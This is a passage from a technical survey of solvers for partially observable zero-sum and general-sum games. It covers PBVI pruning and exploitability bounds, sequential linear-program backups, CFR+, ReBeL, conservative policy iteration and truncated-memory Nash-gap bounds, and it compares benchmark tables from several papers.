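Both the sample and the collection of stored sets keep growing, so Escudie and colleagues use two pruning rules. One deletes a stored set if it isn't the best set at any sampled point. The other deletes a sampled point if the best set for another point does almost as well there, within a chosen tolerance. Either rule alone introduces an error that the user can control. If the solver uses both, the errors can compound, because deleting a point allows the solver to delete sets that were best only there, and without those sets other points can look redundant. They warn that the formal guarantee may then be lost.

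### The exploitability bound

Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any reachable conditional to the nearest sampled one, and let $m$ be the largest reward in absolute size. Over $H$ steps, the exploitability of the strategy satisfies

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;4m\delta\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(t+1)\,\gamma^t.$$

The proof replaces each occupancy state on a path of play with a nearby sampled one. At each step this changes the value by at most $\delta$ times the largest possible difference between two totals over the remaining steps, which is $2m$ per remaining step. The bound is twice the sum of these errors because the computed value can fall short of the game's true value, and the strategy can fall short of the computed value. The 2024 version bounded only the first shortfall, so its bound was half as large. Over an infinite horizon the new bound tends to $4m\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, twice the bound that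 Pineau and colleagues proved for one player.

Suppose rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and the game has ten steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the sum tends to $1+2+\dots+10=55$, so the bound tends to $220\delta$. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.01, $\delta$ must then be below about 0.00005. Total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no strategy can have an exploitability above 20, and the bound is uninformative unless $\delta$ is below about 0.09.

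Reaching such a density is infeasible in most games. In the tenth step of Adversarial Tiger, player 1 can have about 10 million histories, so with two hidden states a conditional can have about 20 million entries. Escudie and colleagues set a sampling distance of 0.1 or 0.2 for most of the games in their 2026 experiments, which is apparently how far a new point must be from the sample. At $\delta=0.1$, the bound for the ten-step example would be 22, worse than the trivial limit of 20. The bound shows that the method converges as the sample gets denser, but users have to measure how good a particular strategy is.

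### Experiments with the first solver

Escudie and colleagues tested three versions of PBVI on undiscounted games, with a limit of two hours per run. One version does no pruning, one prunes stored sets, and one prunes both sets and points. They compared these versions with CFR+ and the HSVI solver of Delage and colleagues. The table shows the exploitability each solver reached.

| Game | Horizon | PBVI, no pruning | PBVI, prunes sets | PBVI, prunes both | HSVI | CFR+ |
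|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | out of time | out of memory |
| MABC | 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | out of time | 0.01 |
| MABC | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | out of time | out of memory |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Recycling Robot | 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | out of time | out of memory |
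| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | out of time | out of memory |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | out of time | out of memory |
| Matching pennies | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Matching pennies | 7 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | out of time | 0.06 |
| Pursuit on a 2 × 2 grid | 4 | 37 | 48 | 1 | out of time | out of memory |

PBVI scaled further than the other two. In the 2024 tests, HSVI's bounds on Competitive Tiger at horizon 7 were −7.31 and 7.31 after two hours, although total rewards in that game can only range from −4.7 to 4.7. The version of PBVI that prunes both sets and points usually had the lowest exploitability, but it is the only version without a formal guarantee.

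At horizon 10, PBVI returned values for nearly every game, but measuring the exploitability of its strategies took too long. The only exploitability reported at that horizon is 0.06, for CFR+ on matching pennies. Results were erratic in the pursuit games, where each capture is worth 100. On one 3 × 3 grid at horizon 4, exploitability was 95 without pruning and 6 with both kinds of pruning.

The computed values can also be misleading. On the same grid at horizon 3, PBVI without pruning computed a value of −22 for a strategy with an exploitability of only 0.92. That value was far too low, since the version with both kinds of pruning found a value of 0 with no measurable exploitability. On Competitive Tiger at horizon 3, CFR+ found a value of 0.00, while the three versions of PBVI computed values between −0.02 and −0.04.

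The comparison leaves out the strongest competitor for short games, the linear program over the written-out game. In Delage and colleagues' experiments, that program solved both tiger games, Recycling Robot, and MABC exactly at horizon 4, but returned no solution for Recycling Robot or Competitive Tiger at horizon 5. PBVI's advantage over the linear program therefore starts at around horizon 5.

### Splitting one step into two linear programs

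The program for the greedy rule has a large number of constraints, and each of them can involve every action after every history of player 1. At the fourth step of Adversarial Tiger, that is up to 648 unknowns per constraint. Escudie and colleagues (2026) reduce this work by letting the planner choose player 1's rule first and player 2's second, as Peralez and colleagues had done for teams. Between the two choices, the planner again keeps an intermediate occupancy state:

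$$\xi'(s,\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1)=\xi(s,\theta_1,\theta_2)\,d_1(a_1\mid\theta_1).$$

The players still move simultaneously. Choosing first in the planner's calculation does not lower player 1's value, because player 2 responds to the probabilities in the rule without seeing the action drawn from it. In matching pennies, player 2 would know that $p=2/5$ but not which side of the coin is up, and the value is still 0.2. The minimax theorem guarantees that choosing first leaves the value unchanged in general. Escudie and colleagues prove that the sequential version is also lossless, and they extract strategies as in the 2025 version.

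The backup works backwards through the two halves of the step.

1. **Player 2's half.** Player 1's rule is fixed in the intermediate state, so the solver can calculate what player 2 would concede for each history $\theta_2$, action $a_2$ and stored set $\Gamma$ of the next step. Call this number $K(\theta_2,a_2,\Gamma)$. It already includes player 2's worst continuation after each observation. The solver then looks for the best mixture $\lambda$ of stored sets:

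$$\text{maximize}\ \sum_{\theta_2}v(\theta_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(\theta_2)\le\sum_\Gamma\lambda(\Gamma)\,K(\theta_2,a_2,\Gamma)\ \text{ for every }\theta_2,a_2,\qquad\sum_\Gamma\lambda(\Gamma)=1,\ \lambda\ge0.$$

   From the solution, it builds one vector for each history and action of player 2 and stores them as a new set.

2. **Player 1's half.** The solver takes each set $\Gamma$ stored for the intermediate state and finds the best rule against it:

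$$\text{maximize}\ \sum_{\theta_2}w(\theta_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(\theta_2)\le\sum_{s,\theta_1,a_1}\xi(s,\theta_1,\theta_2)\,d_1(a_1\mid\theta_1)\,\alpha(s,\theta_1,a_1)\ \text{ for every }\theta_2\text{ and }\alpha\in\Gamma.$$

   It solves one such program per set and keeps the rule with the highest total.

In matching pennies, the first half stores the vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The second half can then test every $p$ against them without recomputing player 2's replies.

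With 20 stored sets of 30 vectors at the fourth step of Adversarial Tiger, player 1's half consists of 20 programs with 1,920 constraints each. Escudie and colleagues write player 2's half with an extra variable for each worst continuation, so by their count it has about as many constraints as the 2025 program. But each constraint involves only two unknowns instead of hundreds. The published program leaves player 2's action out of the labels of these extra variables. Read literally, the program would let player 2 choose a different action for each observation that follows the action, which is impossible and would make player 1's values too low.

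The smaller programs are less flexible because the sequential backup uses a single mixture of the stored strategies for all of player 1's histories, while the 2025 program lets player 1 mix them differently after each history. One sequential backup can therefore achieve less than one backup with the 2025 program, so the solver has to run more of them.

### What "polynomial" refers to

Escudie and colleagues describe their backup as reducing complexity from exponential to polynomial. The exponential complexity is that of a backup that lists every deterministic rule of the opponent. Their 2025 program already avoided this listing, and they acknowledge that it too is polynomial in the number of histories, actions, observations and stored sets, and in the size of the largest set.

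The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. In Adversarial Tiger, player 1 can have 216 histories at the fourth step and about 10 million at the tenth, where player 1's half of a backup would have 30 million action probabilities. A program needs only the histories that have a positive probability at the sampled point, and if player 1's earlier rules were deterministic, there are at most 512 of these at the tenth step. The worst case is still exponential in the horizon. The theorem also covers only a single backup, not how many backups or sampled points the solver needs.

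### Experiments with the sequential backup

Escudie and colleagues ran the same PBVI algorithm with both backups. Each cell gives the running time in seconds, then the strategy's exploitability.

| Game | Horizon | Sequential backup (2026) | Simultaneous backup (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 3 | 0.15 s, 0.00 | 1.1 s, 0.00 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 5 | 30 s, 0.00 | 51 s, 0.00 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 264 s, 0.00 | 485 s, 0.02 |
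| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 287 s, 0.02 | 7,648 s, 0.05 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 14 | 1,840 s, 0.18 | out of time |
| MABC | 4 | 15 s, 0.00 | 312 s, 0.01 |
| MABC | 7 | 178 s, 0.00 | 3,298 s, 0.04 |
| MABC | 10 | 1,377 s, 0.05 | out of time |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 27 s, 0.00 | 5 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 36 s, 0.01 | 15 s, 0.01 |
| Recycling Robot | 7 | 84 s, 0.01 | 1,969 s, 0.02 |
| Recycling Robot | 10 | 1,616 s, 0.00 | 23,798 s, 0.05 |
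| Competitive Tiger | 3 | 48 s, 0.02 | 45 s, 0.02 |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 60 s, 0.01 | 119 s, 0.00 |
| Competitive Tiger | 5 | 152 s, 0.03 | 322 s, 0.02 |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 450 s, 0.08 | 1,685 s, 0.06 |
| Competitive Tiger | 10 | 847 s, 0.03 | out of time |

The largest speedup was on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, where the sequential backup took 287 seconds and the simultaneous one took 7,648, about 27 times as long. The sequential strategy was also less exploitable. Escudie and colleagues explain that faster backups leave time for more rounds of sampling, and that a denser sample gives better strategies.

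On Recycling Robot, the sequential backup was slower at horizons 3 and 4, by a factor of more than five at horizon 3. Splitting each step doubles the number of steps to plan and roughly doubles the number of sampled points, and in short games, where the linear programs are already small, this extra work can outweigh the time saved. On Competitive Tiger at horizons 4, 5 and 7, the sequential backup was faster but its strategies were more exploitable. The less flexible mixtures may be part of the reason, though the experiments don't isolate that effect. This game is an exception to the paper's claim that the sequential backup is never more exploitable at the largest horizons.

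The times are hard to compare exactly because the two backups didn't stop at the same exploitability. In *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) reran PBVI with the simultaneous backup on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10. It took 956 seconds and reached an exploitability of 0.18, which they note is an approximation. Exploitability also has to be judged relative to the game's value. An exploitability of 0.05 is small on Recycling Robot at horizon 10, where the value is about 0.6, but large on MABC, where the value is only 0.17.

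For small games, CFR+ was often the better choice. It solved Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, in 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the sequential solver. It was also faster on MABC at horizons 3 and 4. On Competitive Tiger at horizon 3, it reached an exploitability of 0.00 in 17 seconds, while the sequential solver took 48 seconds to reach 0.02. At horizon 7, CFR+ ran out of memory on all four larger games, while the sequential solver finished each in less than eight minutes.

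## Solvers that update strategies directly

HSVI and PBVI estimate the value of each occupancy state and derive strategies from those values. Other methods update strategies directly. The classic one is a linear program, which is still the best choice for games small enough to write out in full. Regret minimisation scales to larger games and underlies the strongest poker programs. Conservative policy iteration, published in October 2026, combines strategy updates with the linear programs of PBVI.

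### The sequence-form linear program

The probability that a player makes a particular series of moves is the product of its action probabilities at each step, so the expected reward isn't linear in those probabilities. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996) avoided these products by using different variables. Their sequence form assigns a weight $x$ to each sequence (a history followed by an action), equal to the product of the player's own action probabilities along the sequence.

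In the earlier example, a player takes two steps, each to the left or right, without observing anything and earns 1 for ending two places from the start. "Always left" gives a weight of 1 to "left" and to "left, left", and "always right" gives a weight of 1 to "right" and to "right, right". Averaging the two strategies' weights gives 0.5 to each of these four sequences. The weight of "left, left" divided by the weight of "left" is 1, so a player who went left goes left again with probability 1. The player therefore earns 1 with the averaged weights, compared with only 0.5 when the action probabilities were averaged.

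Player 1's best strategy is the solution of

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad&u(\varnothing)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&u(\theta_2)\le\sum_{\theta_1,a_1}x(\theta_1a_1)\,R(\theta_1a_1,\theta_2a_2)+\sum_{z_2}u(\theta_2a_2z_2)\quad\text{for every }\theta_2,a_2,\\&\sum_{a_1}x(\theta_1a_1)=x(\theta_1^-)\quad\text{for every }\theta_1,\qquad x(\varnothing)=1,\quad x\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta_1^-$ is player 1's history without its last observation, and $\varnothing$ is the empty history. The number $R$ is the discounted reward for a pair of sequences of equal length, multiplied by the probability that chance supplies the observations in them. The variable $u(\theta_2)$ is the reward player 1 can still collect once player 2 has history $\theta_2$, weighted by the probability of reaching that history, and it is zero after the last step. In hidden matching pennies, the constraints reduce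 to $u\le3p-1$ and $u\le1-2p$, which give $p=2/5$.

If neither player forgets anything, the program returns an exact equilibrium, and its dual gives player 2's strategy. The strategies are safe because the constraints cover everything the opponent could do from the first step on.

This approach needs a lot of memory. In Competitive Tiger at horizon 4, each player has 7,540 sequences, but $R$ needs an entry for every pair of sequences that can occur together, up to 48 million in the last step. At horizon 5 there are up to 6.9 billion entries, which would take 55 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Delage and colleagues ran their linear program with 16 gigabytes of memory, and it solved horizon 4 but returned no result for horizon 5.

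### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich and colleagues (2007) avoided the large matrix by improving both strategies in small steps. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), starts with both players choosing at random. In each iteration it goes through every history of each player and asks how much better each action would have done there than the player's current mixture. This difference is the action's regret, and CFR keeps a running total $G$ for each action after each history. In the next iteration, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

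$$\pi(a\mid\theta)=\frac{\max(G(\theta,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(G(\theta,a'),0)}.$$

If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

In the version of matching pennies where player 2 gets a glimpse of the coin that is correct 80% of the time, both players choose heads half the time in the first iteration. The glimpse and the coin both show heads with probability $0.5\cdot0.8=0.4$, and the glimpse shows heads while the coin shows tails with probability $0.5\cdot0.2=0.1$. With these weights, after a glimpse of heads, player 2 loses $0.4\cdot2-0.1=0.7$ by guessing heads, $-0.4+0.1=-0.3$ by guessing tails, and 0.2 with the current mixture. The regret is 0.5 for tails and −0.5 for heads, so in the next iteration player 2 always guesses tails after this glimpse.

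The weights include the opponent's and chance's probabilities but leave out the player's own probability of reaching the history. CFR thus treats the player as if it had tried to reach that history, which is why the regrets are called counterfactual. It can keep improving a player's choices in situations the player currently avoids.

CFR+, which Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after every iteration. The effect shows up quickly in matching pennies without the glimpse. After one iteration of either method, player 1 switches to always heads and player 2 to always tails. Guessing heads would now have cost player 2 an extra 3, so in CFR its total for heads falls to −3.25. Player 1 then learns to place tails 88% of the time. Guessing heads would now have been better for player 2 by 1.375, but the total is still −1.875, so player 2 goes on guessing tails. In CFR+ the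 total for heads had been reset to zero, and player 2 guesses heads 85% of the time in the fourth iteration. (The published CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average.)

The strategies from individual iterations swing back and forth like this and can be highly exploitable, but their average over all iterations converges to an equilibrium. The general bound on the average strategy's exploitability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. In matching pennies, this bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.01 after 720,000 iterations.

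The totals take little space, with only 7,540 per player for Competitive Tiger at horizon 4. But each iteration has to visit every pair of histories, including about 3 million pairs in the last step. In the 2025 tests by Escudie and colleagues, CFR+ ran out of memory on this game, probably because the implementation stored the whole tree.

### Searching over public beliefs

Poker programs can't visit the whole tree of a large game in every iteration, so they solve the part just ahead during play. This requires a description of the current situation that doesn't depend on either player's private cards. ReBeL (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gets one from a thought experiment in which the players can't see their own cards. Before each move, a player announces how likely they are to take each action with each possible hand, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action at random using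 the probabilities for the actual hand. Everything the players know is then public, so they share one belief about both hands.

ReBeL trains a neural network to estimate the value of each such public belief. During play it runs CFR over the next few moves and uses the network's estimates for positions beyond them. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit hold'em. The approach suits poker because the betting is public and each player has only 1,326 possible hands. Without public observations, the belief has to cover every private history. In Competitive Tiger, each player has 20,736 possible histories at the fifth step.

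Real opponents don't announce their strategies, so public-belief search has the same safety problem as planning with the occupancy state. It can return "always heads" in hidden matching pennies. The network also has no unique target to learn, as Delage and colleagues note. "Always heads" and "always tails" give player 1 different values for each side of the coin but the same average at $p=2/5$, and a solver could train the network on either.

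ReBeL deals with the safety problem by stopping CFR at a random iteration and continuing from that iteration's belief. In matching pennies, player 1's probability of heads moves above and below 2/5 between iterations. Player 2 replies with tails when it is above and heads when it is below. An opponent who doesn't know which iteration was chosen faces the mixture of these replies, which approaches 2/5 heads. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL plays an approximate equilibrium, with an error that depends on the number of CFR iterations and the accuracy of the network. Users rarely know how accurate the network is, so they usually can't calculate the error bound for a particular run.

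Sokota and colleagues instead change the game so that each late decision has only one solution. They add a small bonus to each player's payoff for randomness, measured by the entropy of the player's choices. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in matching pennies, player 1 places heads with probability 0.409, and player 2's only best reply is to guess heads with probability 0.393. Always guessing heads is no longer a solution, and player 2's exploitability in the original game is 0.015. But with a weight of 1, player 1 places heads with probability 0.49 and has an exploitability of 0.18.

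The bonus therefore has to shrink during the run. Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking it reduces exploitability in practice, but object that the method has no formal guarantee of reaching an equilibrium of the original game.

### Conservative policy iteration

CFR updates strategies without a value function, while PBVI stores more values as it samples more points. In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues proposed conservative policy iteration (CPI), which falls between the two. It keeps one current strategy per player and evaluates only those strategies.

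A single set of α-vectors describes the worst-case value of one strategy, whereas PBVI needs one set for each strategy it stores. Each iteration of CPI works as follows.

1. **Simulate forward.** Starting from the initial distribution, the solver applies both players' current rules and computes the occupancy state at each step.
2. **Improve locally.** Going back from the last step, it solves one linear program per player at each occupancy state. The program finds the player's best rule for this step, given that the player follows its own current rules afterwards and the opponent replies as harmfully as possible.
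3. **Average.** It moves the current rule only part of the way towards the new one. With step size $\alpha_k$, the average becomes $(1-\alpha_k)$ times the old average plus $\alpha_k$ times the new rule.
4. **Explore.** It mixes in a small, shrinking probability of choosing at random, so that no history drops out of the occupancy state.
5. **Evaluate.** It computes the vectors of the resulting rule, which the linear programs one step earlier will use.

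CPI uses the linear program from the simultaneous version of PBVI, with a single stored set. At the fourth step of Adversarial Tiger, the program has about 7,800 constraints, compared with 154,000 in the earlier example with 20 stored sets. It doesn't grow as the solver runs, because CPI never stores more than one strategy. CPI also needs no separate procedure to extract a strategy.

Suppose both players choose heads or tails at the same time, with the usual payoffs. Player 1's program immediately returns $p=2/5$. If player 1 starts at 0.5 with step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its average moves to 0.45, 0.433 and 0.425. Player 2's average does the same, and both converge to the equilibrium.

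### What the convergence theorem requires

Escudie and colleagues state that CPI converges to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. The result requires step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The noise, including exploration, must meet standard conditions that limit its cumulative effect. The updates from the linear programs must stay close enough to an idealised process in which both strategies change continuously. The guarantee also assumes exact local programs and sufficient coverage. It does not bound the speed of convergence or the exploitability after a given number of iterations.

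The proof uses the gap between the worst-case totals of the two players' strategies, which is zero only at an equilibrium. According to the proof, this gap keeps shrinking in the continuous process, provided that changes at later steps are small enough not to cancel improvements at earlier ones. This relies on a lemma that whenever a player can safely improve its whole strategy, local improvement at some step will produce such an improvement.

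Hidden matching pennies appears to be a counterexample. Player 1's program again returns a 2/5 probability of heads, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.45, 0.433 and 0.425. Player 2 now moves in the second step, where its program takes player 1's probability of heads as given. That probability is always above 2/5, and exploration only raises it, so the program always returns "always tails". Player 2's average probability of guessing heads falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then 0.167, and continues toward zero. "Always tails" has an exploitability of 0.8. Even if player 1 were at exactly 2/5, both guesses would look equally good in the second step, and no local program would find the improvement.

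In an appendix, Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of backward recursion isn't enough for games with sequential moves. They modify the linear program to keep information about earlier decisions and report that the modified version converged on Kuhn poker, but they call the implementation a proof of concept and leave a systematic study for later. They argue that most of their test games don't need the change because the players move simultaneously, but hidden matching pennies is also a simultaneous-move POSG, in which some actions have no effect. The same problem could arise in any game where an early move stays hidden and affects later rewards.

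### Results at long horizons

Escudie and colleagues compared CPI with PBVI, HSVI and CFR+ on four games. Each cell gives the running time (including time spent measuring exploitability), followed by the exploitability. HSVI ran out of time on every game in the table.

| Game | Horizon | CPI | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABC | 10 | 100 s, 0.01 | 637 s, 0.01 | 380 s, 0.02 |
| MABC | 100 | 1,920 s, 0.03 | out of time | 10,042 s, 0.2 |
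| Recycling Robot | 10 | 505 s, 0.07 | 3,232 s, 0.06 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |
| Recycling Robot | 100 | 4,180 s, 0.68 | out of time | 13,087 s, 2 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 248 s, 0.13 | 866 s, 0.10 | 459 s, 0.13 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824 s, 0.24 | 956 s, 0.18 | 3,901 s, 0.30 |
| Matching pennies | 50 | 217 s, 0.00 | out of time | 718 s, 0.03 |

CPI did best on the longest games. On MABC at horizon 100, where the value is 1.06, CFR+ could lose almost a fifth of the value to a perfect opponent, while CPI could lose about 3%. But on Recycling Robot at horizon 100, CPI's exploitability of 0.68 is large compared with the value of about 4.9.

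On Adversarial Tiger, PBVI produced less exploitable strategies than CPI at horizons 7 and 10. Escudie and colleagues explain that this game suits methods that cover a broad range of occupancy states. CPI improves its strategies only along the path produced by the two current strategies, so it can miss situations that an opponent would reach by deviating.

The running times are biased toward CPI in the comparison with CFR+. CPI already keeps the worst-case value of each strategy, so it can estimate exploitability with almost no extra computation, whereas CFR+ has to compute it separately. Without that measurement, CFR+ took 556 seconds on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, less than CPI's 824, and 433 seconds on MABC at horizon 30, more than CPI's 360. The fivefold difference at horizon 100 may therefore come largely from the measurement. The measurement doesn't explain CPI's lower exploitability,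 which at horizon 30 was 0.01 against 0.06 for CFR+.

### Comparing tables across papers

The same solver can look very different from one paper to the next. Escudie and colleagues used PBVI with the simultaneous backup as a baseline for their sequential solver, and used PBVI again as a baseline for CPI.

| Game | Horizon | PBVI in the sequential-solver paper | PBVI in the CPI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
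| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 485 s, 0.02 | 866 s, 0.10 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 956 s, 0.18 |
| MABC | 7 | 3,298 s, 0.04 | 190 s, 0.005 |
| MABC | 10 | out of time | 637 s, 0.01 |
| Recycling Robot | 10 | 23,798 s, 0.05 | 3,232 s, 0.06 |

A shorter run could explain the higher exploitability on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, but at horizon 7 the later run took longer and also had higher exploitability. On MABC, the later run was much faster and better. The runs probably differed in their sampling and pruning settings, and the exploitability figures in the CPI paper are approximate. The 2025 paper can't resolve the discrepancy because its exploitability measurements timed out at horizon 10.

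The CPI paper also leaves out the sequential solver, which is the strongest competitor on some of these games. On Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, that solver had reached an exploitability of 0.02 in 287 seconds, far better than CPI's 0.24 in 824 seconds. On Recycling Robot at horizon 10, it took 1,616 seconds, longer than CPI, but reached an exploitability of 0.00 against CPI's 0.07. CPI did better on MABC at horizon 10, reaching 0.01 in 100 seconds against the sequential solver's 0.05 in 1,377 seconds.

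CFR+ improved the most between papers. In both the 2025 paper and the sequential-solver paper, it ran out of memory on Adversarial Tiger, MABC and Recycling Robot at horizon 7. In the CPI paper, it finished all three at that horizon and also finished MABC and Recycling Robot at horizon 100. The new version merges equivalent histories, as the team solvers do, instead of working on the full tree. When Escudie and colleagues switched off the reductions, CFR+ took 1,614 seconds on MABC at horizon 5 instead of about 80, and CPI took 2,176 seconds instead of 29. Much of the progress at long horizons may therefore come from merging histories. The CPI paper doesn't include Competitive Tiger, where CFR+ had run out of memory at horizon 4.

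The matching pennies benchmark differs between papers. In the 2025 paper, its value is 0.2 at horizon 2 and 0.6 at horizon 4, because the first step only places a coin. In the CPI paper, its value is 0.4 at horizon 2 and 0.8 at horizon 4. Either the CPI paper counts the steps differently, or both players choose in the same step. If they choose together, the benchmark avoids the hidden earlier move that causes trouble for CPI.

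In 2022, the sequence-form linear program finished 15 of 18 tests and was fastest or tied for fastest in all 15, but it is missing from the main tables of all three later papers. At horizon 4, CPI took 23 seconds on MABC, 16 on Adversarial Tiger and 42 on Recycling Robot, with small errors on the last two. The linear program took 3, 8 and 13 seconds on the same games. The computers differed, but the newer solvers have a clear advantage only in games too large for the linear program. Merging histories might let the linear program solve larger games too, at least ones like Recycling Robot, but the main tables include no such test.

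## Approximation in infinite-horizon and general-sum games

HSVI stops when its upper and lower bounds meet, which works because both bound the same number. In a zero-sum game, this number is the value, which all equilibria share, and in a team it is the reward of the best joint policy. A general-sum game, where the players' interests conflict only partly, has no such number. An infinite horizon adds a separate difficulty because histories grow without limit.

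### A game without a single value

Suppose two firms each adopt technical standard A or B. They profit only if they adopt the same one, and each has a favourite.

| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 adopts B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The game has three equilibria: both firms adopt A, both adopt B, or each picks its favourite with probability 3/4 and earns 0.75 on average. Firm 1's equilibrium reward is therefore 3, 1 or 0.75. Upper and lower bounds on this reward that hold for every equilibrium stay at least 2.25 apart, however long the solver runs.

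A zero-sum solver could treat firm 2 as an opponent that only tries to minimize firm 1's payoff. Its bounds would meet at 0.75, which firm 1 can guarantee by adopting A with probability 1/4. Firm 2 can likewise guarantee itself 0.75 by adopting B with probability 1/4. But these two strategies are not an equilibrium, because firm 2 adopts A with probability 3/4 and firm 1 could earn 2.25 by always adopting A.

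Backups have the same problem. Suppose that one step earlier, firm 1 can take a payment of 2 and leave the market. Staying is worth 3 if both firms will adopt A and 1 if both will adopt B, so the solver can't value the earlier step until someone chooses an equilibrium for the later one. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013), which plans for players who see the state, assumes a fixed rule that selects an equilibrium in every one-step game. But a small change in rewards can then change the values abruptly. If the rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total reward, lowering firm 1's prize for A from 3 to 2.99 switches the selection to B, and firm 1's reward falls from about 3 to 1. HSVI relies on neighbouring points having similar values, which such a rule doesn't guarantee.

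Researchers therefore bound the Nash gap instead. This is the most any player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For the two cautious strategies, the gap is $2.25-0.75=1.5$. Solving one POMDP per player gives the gap for a given set of strategies, but it doesn't show how to find better strategies.

Even in one-shot general-sum games, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so specialists doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Many results use correlated equilibrium instead, in which a mediator draws a joint plan at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. If the mediator tosses a coin to choose between the two standards, each firm gets 2 on average. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement, because each player must decide whether to obey before hearing its part.

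### Remembering only a recent window

Discounting lets a solver ignore rewards after some step, such as step 149 in the opening section's example. But a player with two actions and two observations can have more than $10^{89}$ histories of that length, so the solver must also limit how much each player remembers.

Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove a bound on the loss that forgetting can cause. They start from the common-information approach that Nayyar and colleagues introduced in 2013, which splits each player's information into a part that everyone knows and a private part. At each step, each player uses the common part to choose a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of its private part. The players then face a game whose state is a public belief about the hidden state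 and everyone's private information.

In the truncated game, players keep only the last $\ell$ pieces of common and private information. Since nobody remembers what came before the window, the model starts each window from an arbitrary fixed belief and updates it with the contents of the window. This gives a game with finitely many states and actions, which always has an equilibrium. If the players use that equilibrium in the original game, their Nash gap is at most

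$$\varepsilon(\ell)=\frac{2\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[4f(\ell)+4\gamma\, g(\ell)+\max_i f_i(\ell)\Big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest reward in absolute size. The number $f(\ell)$ is the largest error that the window causes in the public belief, and $f_i(\ell)$ is the largest error in player $i$'s own belief about the state and the others' recent private information. The number $g(\ell)$ is the largest error in predicting what will become public. The theorem assumes that all three shrink to zero as the window grows.

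In Sang and Maheshwari's example, one player's public actions steer a hidden state, and everyone sees the same noisy signal of it. Each of the other players also sees a private state, which is redrawn at random at every step. Since $g$ is zero and both belief errors are at most $\alpha^\ell$ for some $\alpha<1$, the bound falls by a constant factor with each extra step of memory. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is $4{,}000\cdot0.5^\ell$, and a window of 16 steps brings it below 0.1. If the steering player has two actions and the signal has two values, the truncated game with that window has about 4.3 billion states. The theorem guarantees that a good finite-memory equilibrium exists, but Sang and Maheshwari give no algorithm for finding it and run no experiments.

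The forgetting assumption is strong. In the example, $\alpha$ is the share of a difference between two hidden states that can survive one transition, multiplied by the largest ratio between a signal's probabilities in two states. For a signal that is right 85% of the time, this ratio is $0.85/0.15\approx5.7$, so $\alpha$ is below 1 only if less than 18% of any difference survives. The tiger problem violates the assumption because the tiger stays put while the players listen. After fifty growls from the left and then eight from each side, players who heard them all are almost certain that the tiger is on the left. Players who remember only the last 16 growls think the tiger is equally likely to be on either side.

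The theorem also assumes that the public belief doesn't depend on the players' strategies. This excludes hidden matching pennies, where player 2's belief that the coin is heads equals player 1's probability of placing heads. It also excludes poker, because what a bet reveals about a hand depends on how the player bets with other hands.

Discounting also matters because, without it, a game can satisfy a forgetting condition and still have no long-run average value. Chatterjee and colleagues showed this by adapting Ziliotto's example.

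### Sharing information

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) turns the common-information approach into an algorithm for finite horizons. The planner works backwards from the last step. For every possible value of the common information, it solves a one-step game in which the players choose prescriptions, then uses the resulting values to solve the games one step earlier.

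If the players remember everything, the number of combinations of common and private information grows exponentially with the number of steps, however much they share. The planner therefore keeps only recent common information. To bound the resulting error, Liu and Zhang assume observability. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the distributions they produce over the players' joint observations must differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. For growls that are right 85% of the time, this fraction is 0.7.

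This assumption permits the long run of left growls followed by a balanced window. The planner is inaccurate for that history, but it occurs so rarely that it hardly affects the expected reward. Liu and Zhang therefore bound the average error over the histories that occur in play, whereas Sang and Maheshwari need a bound for every history.

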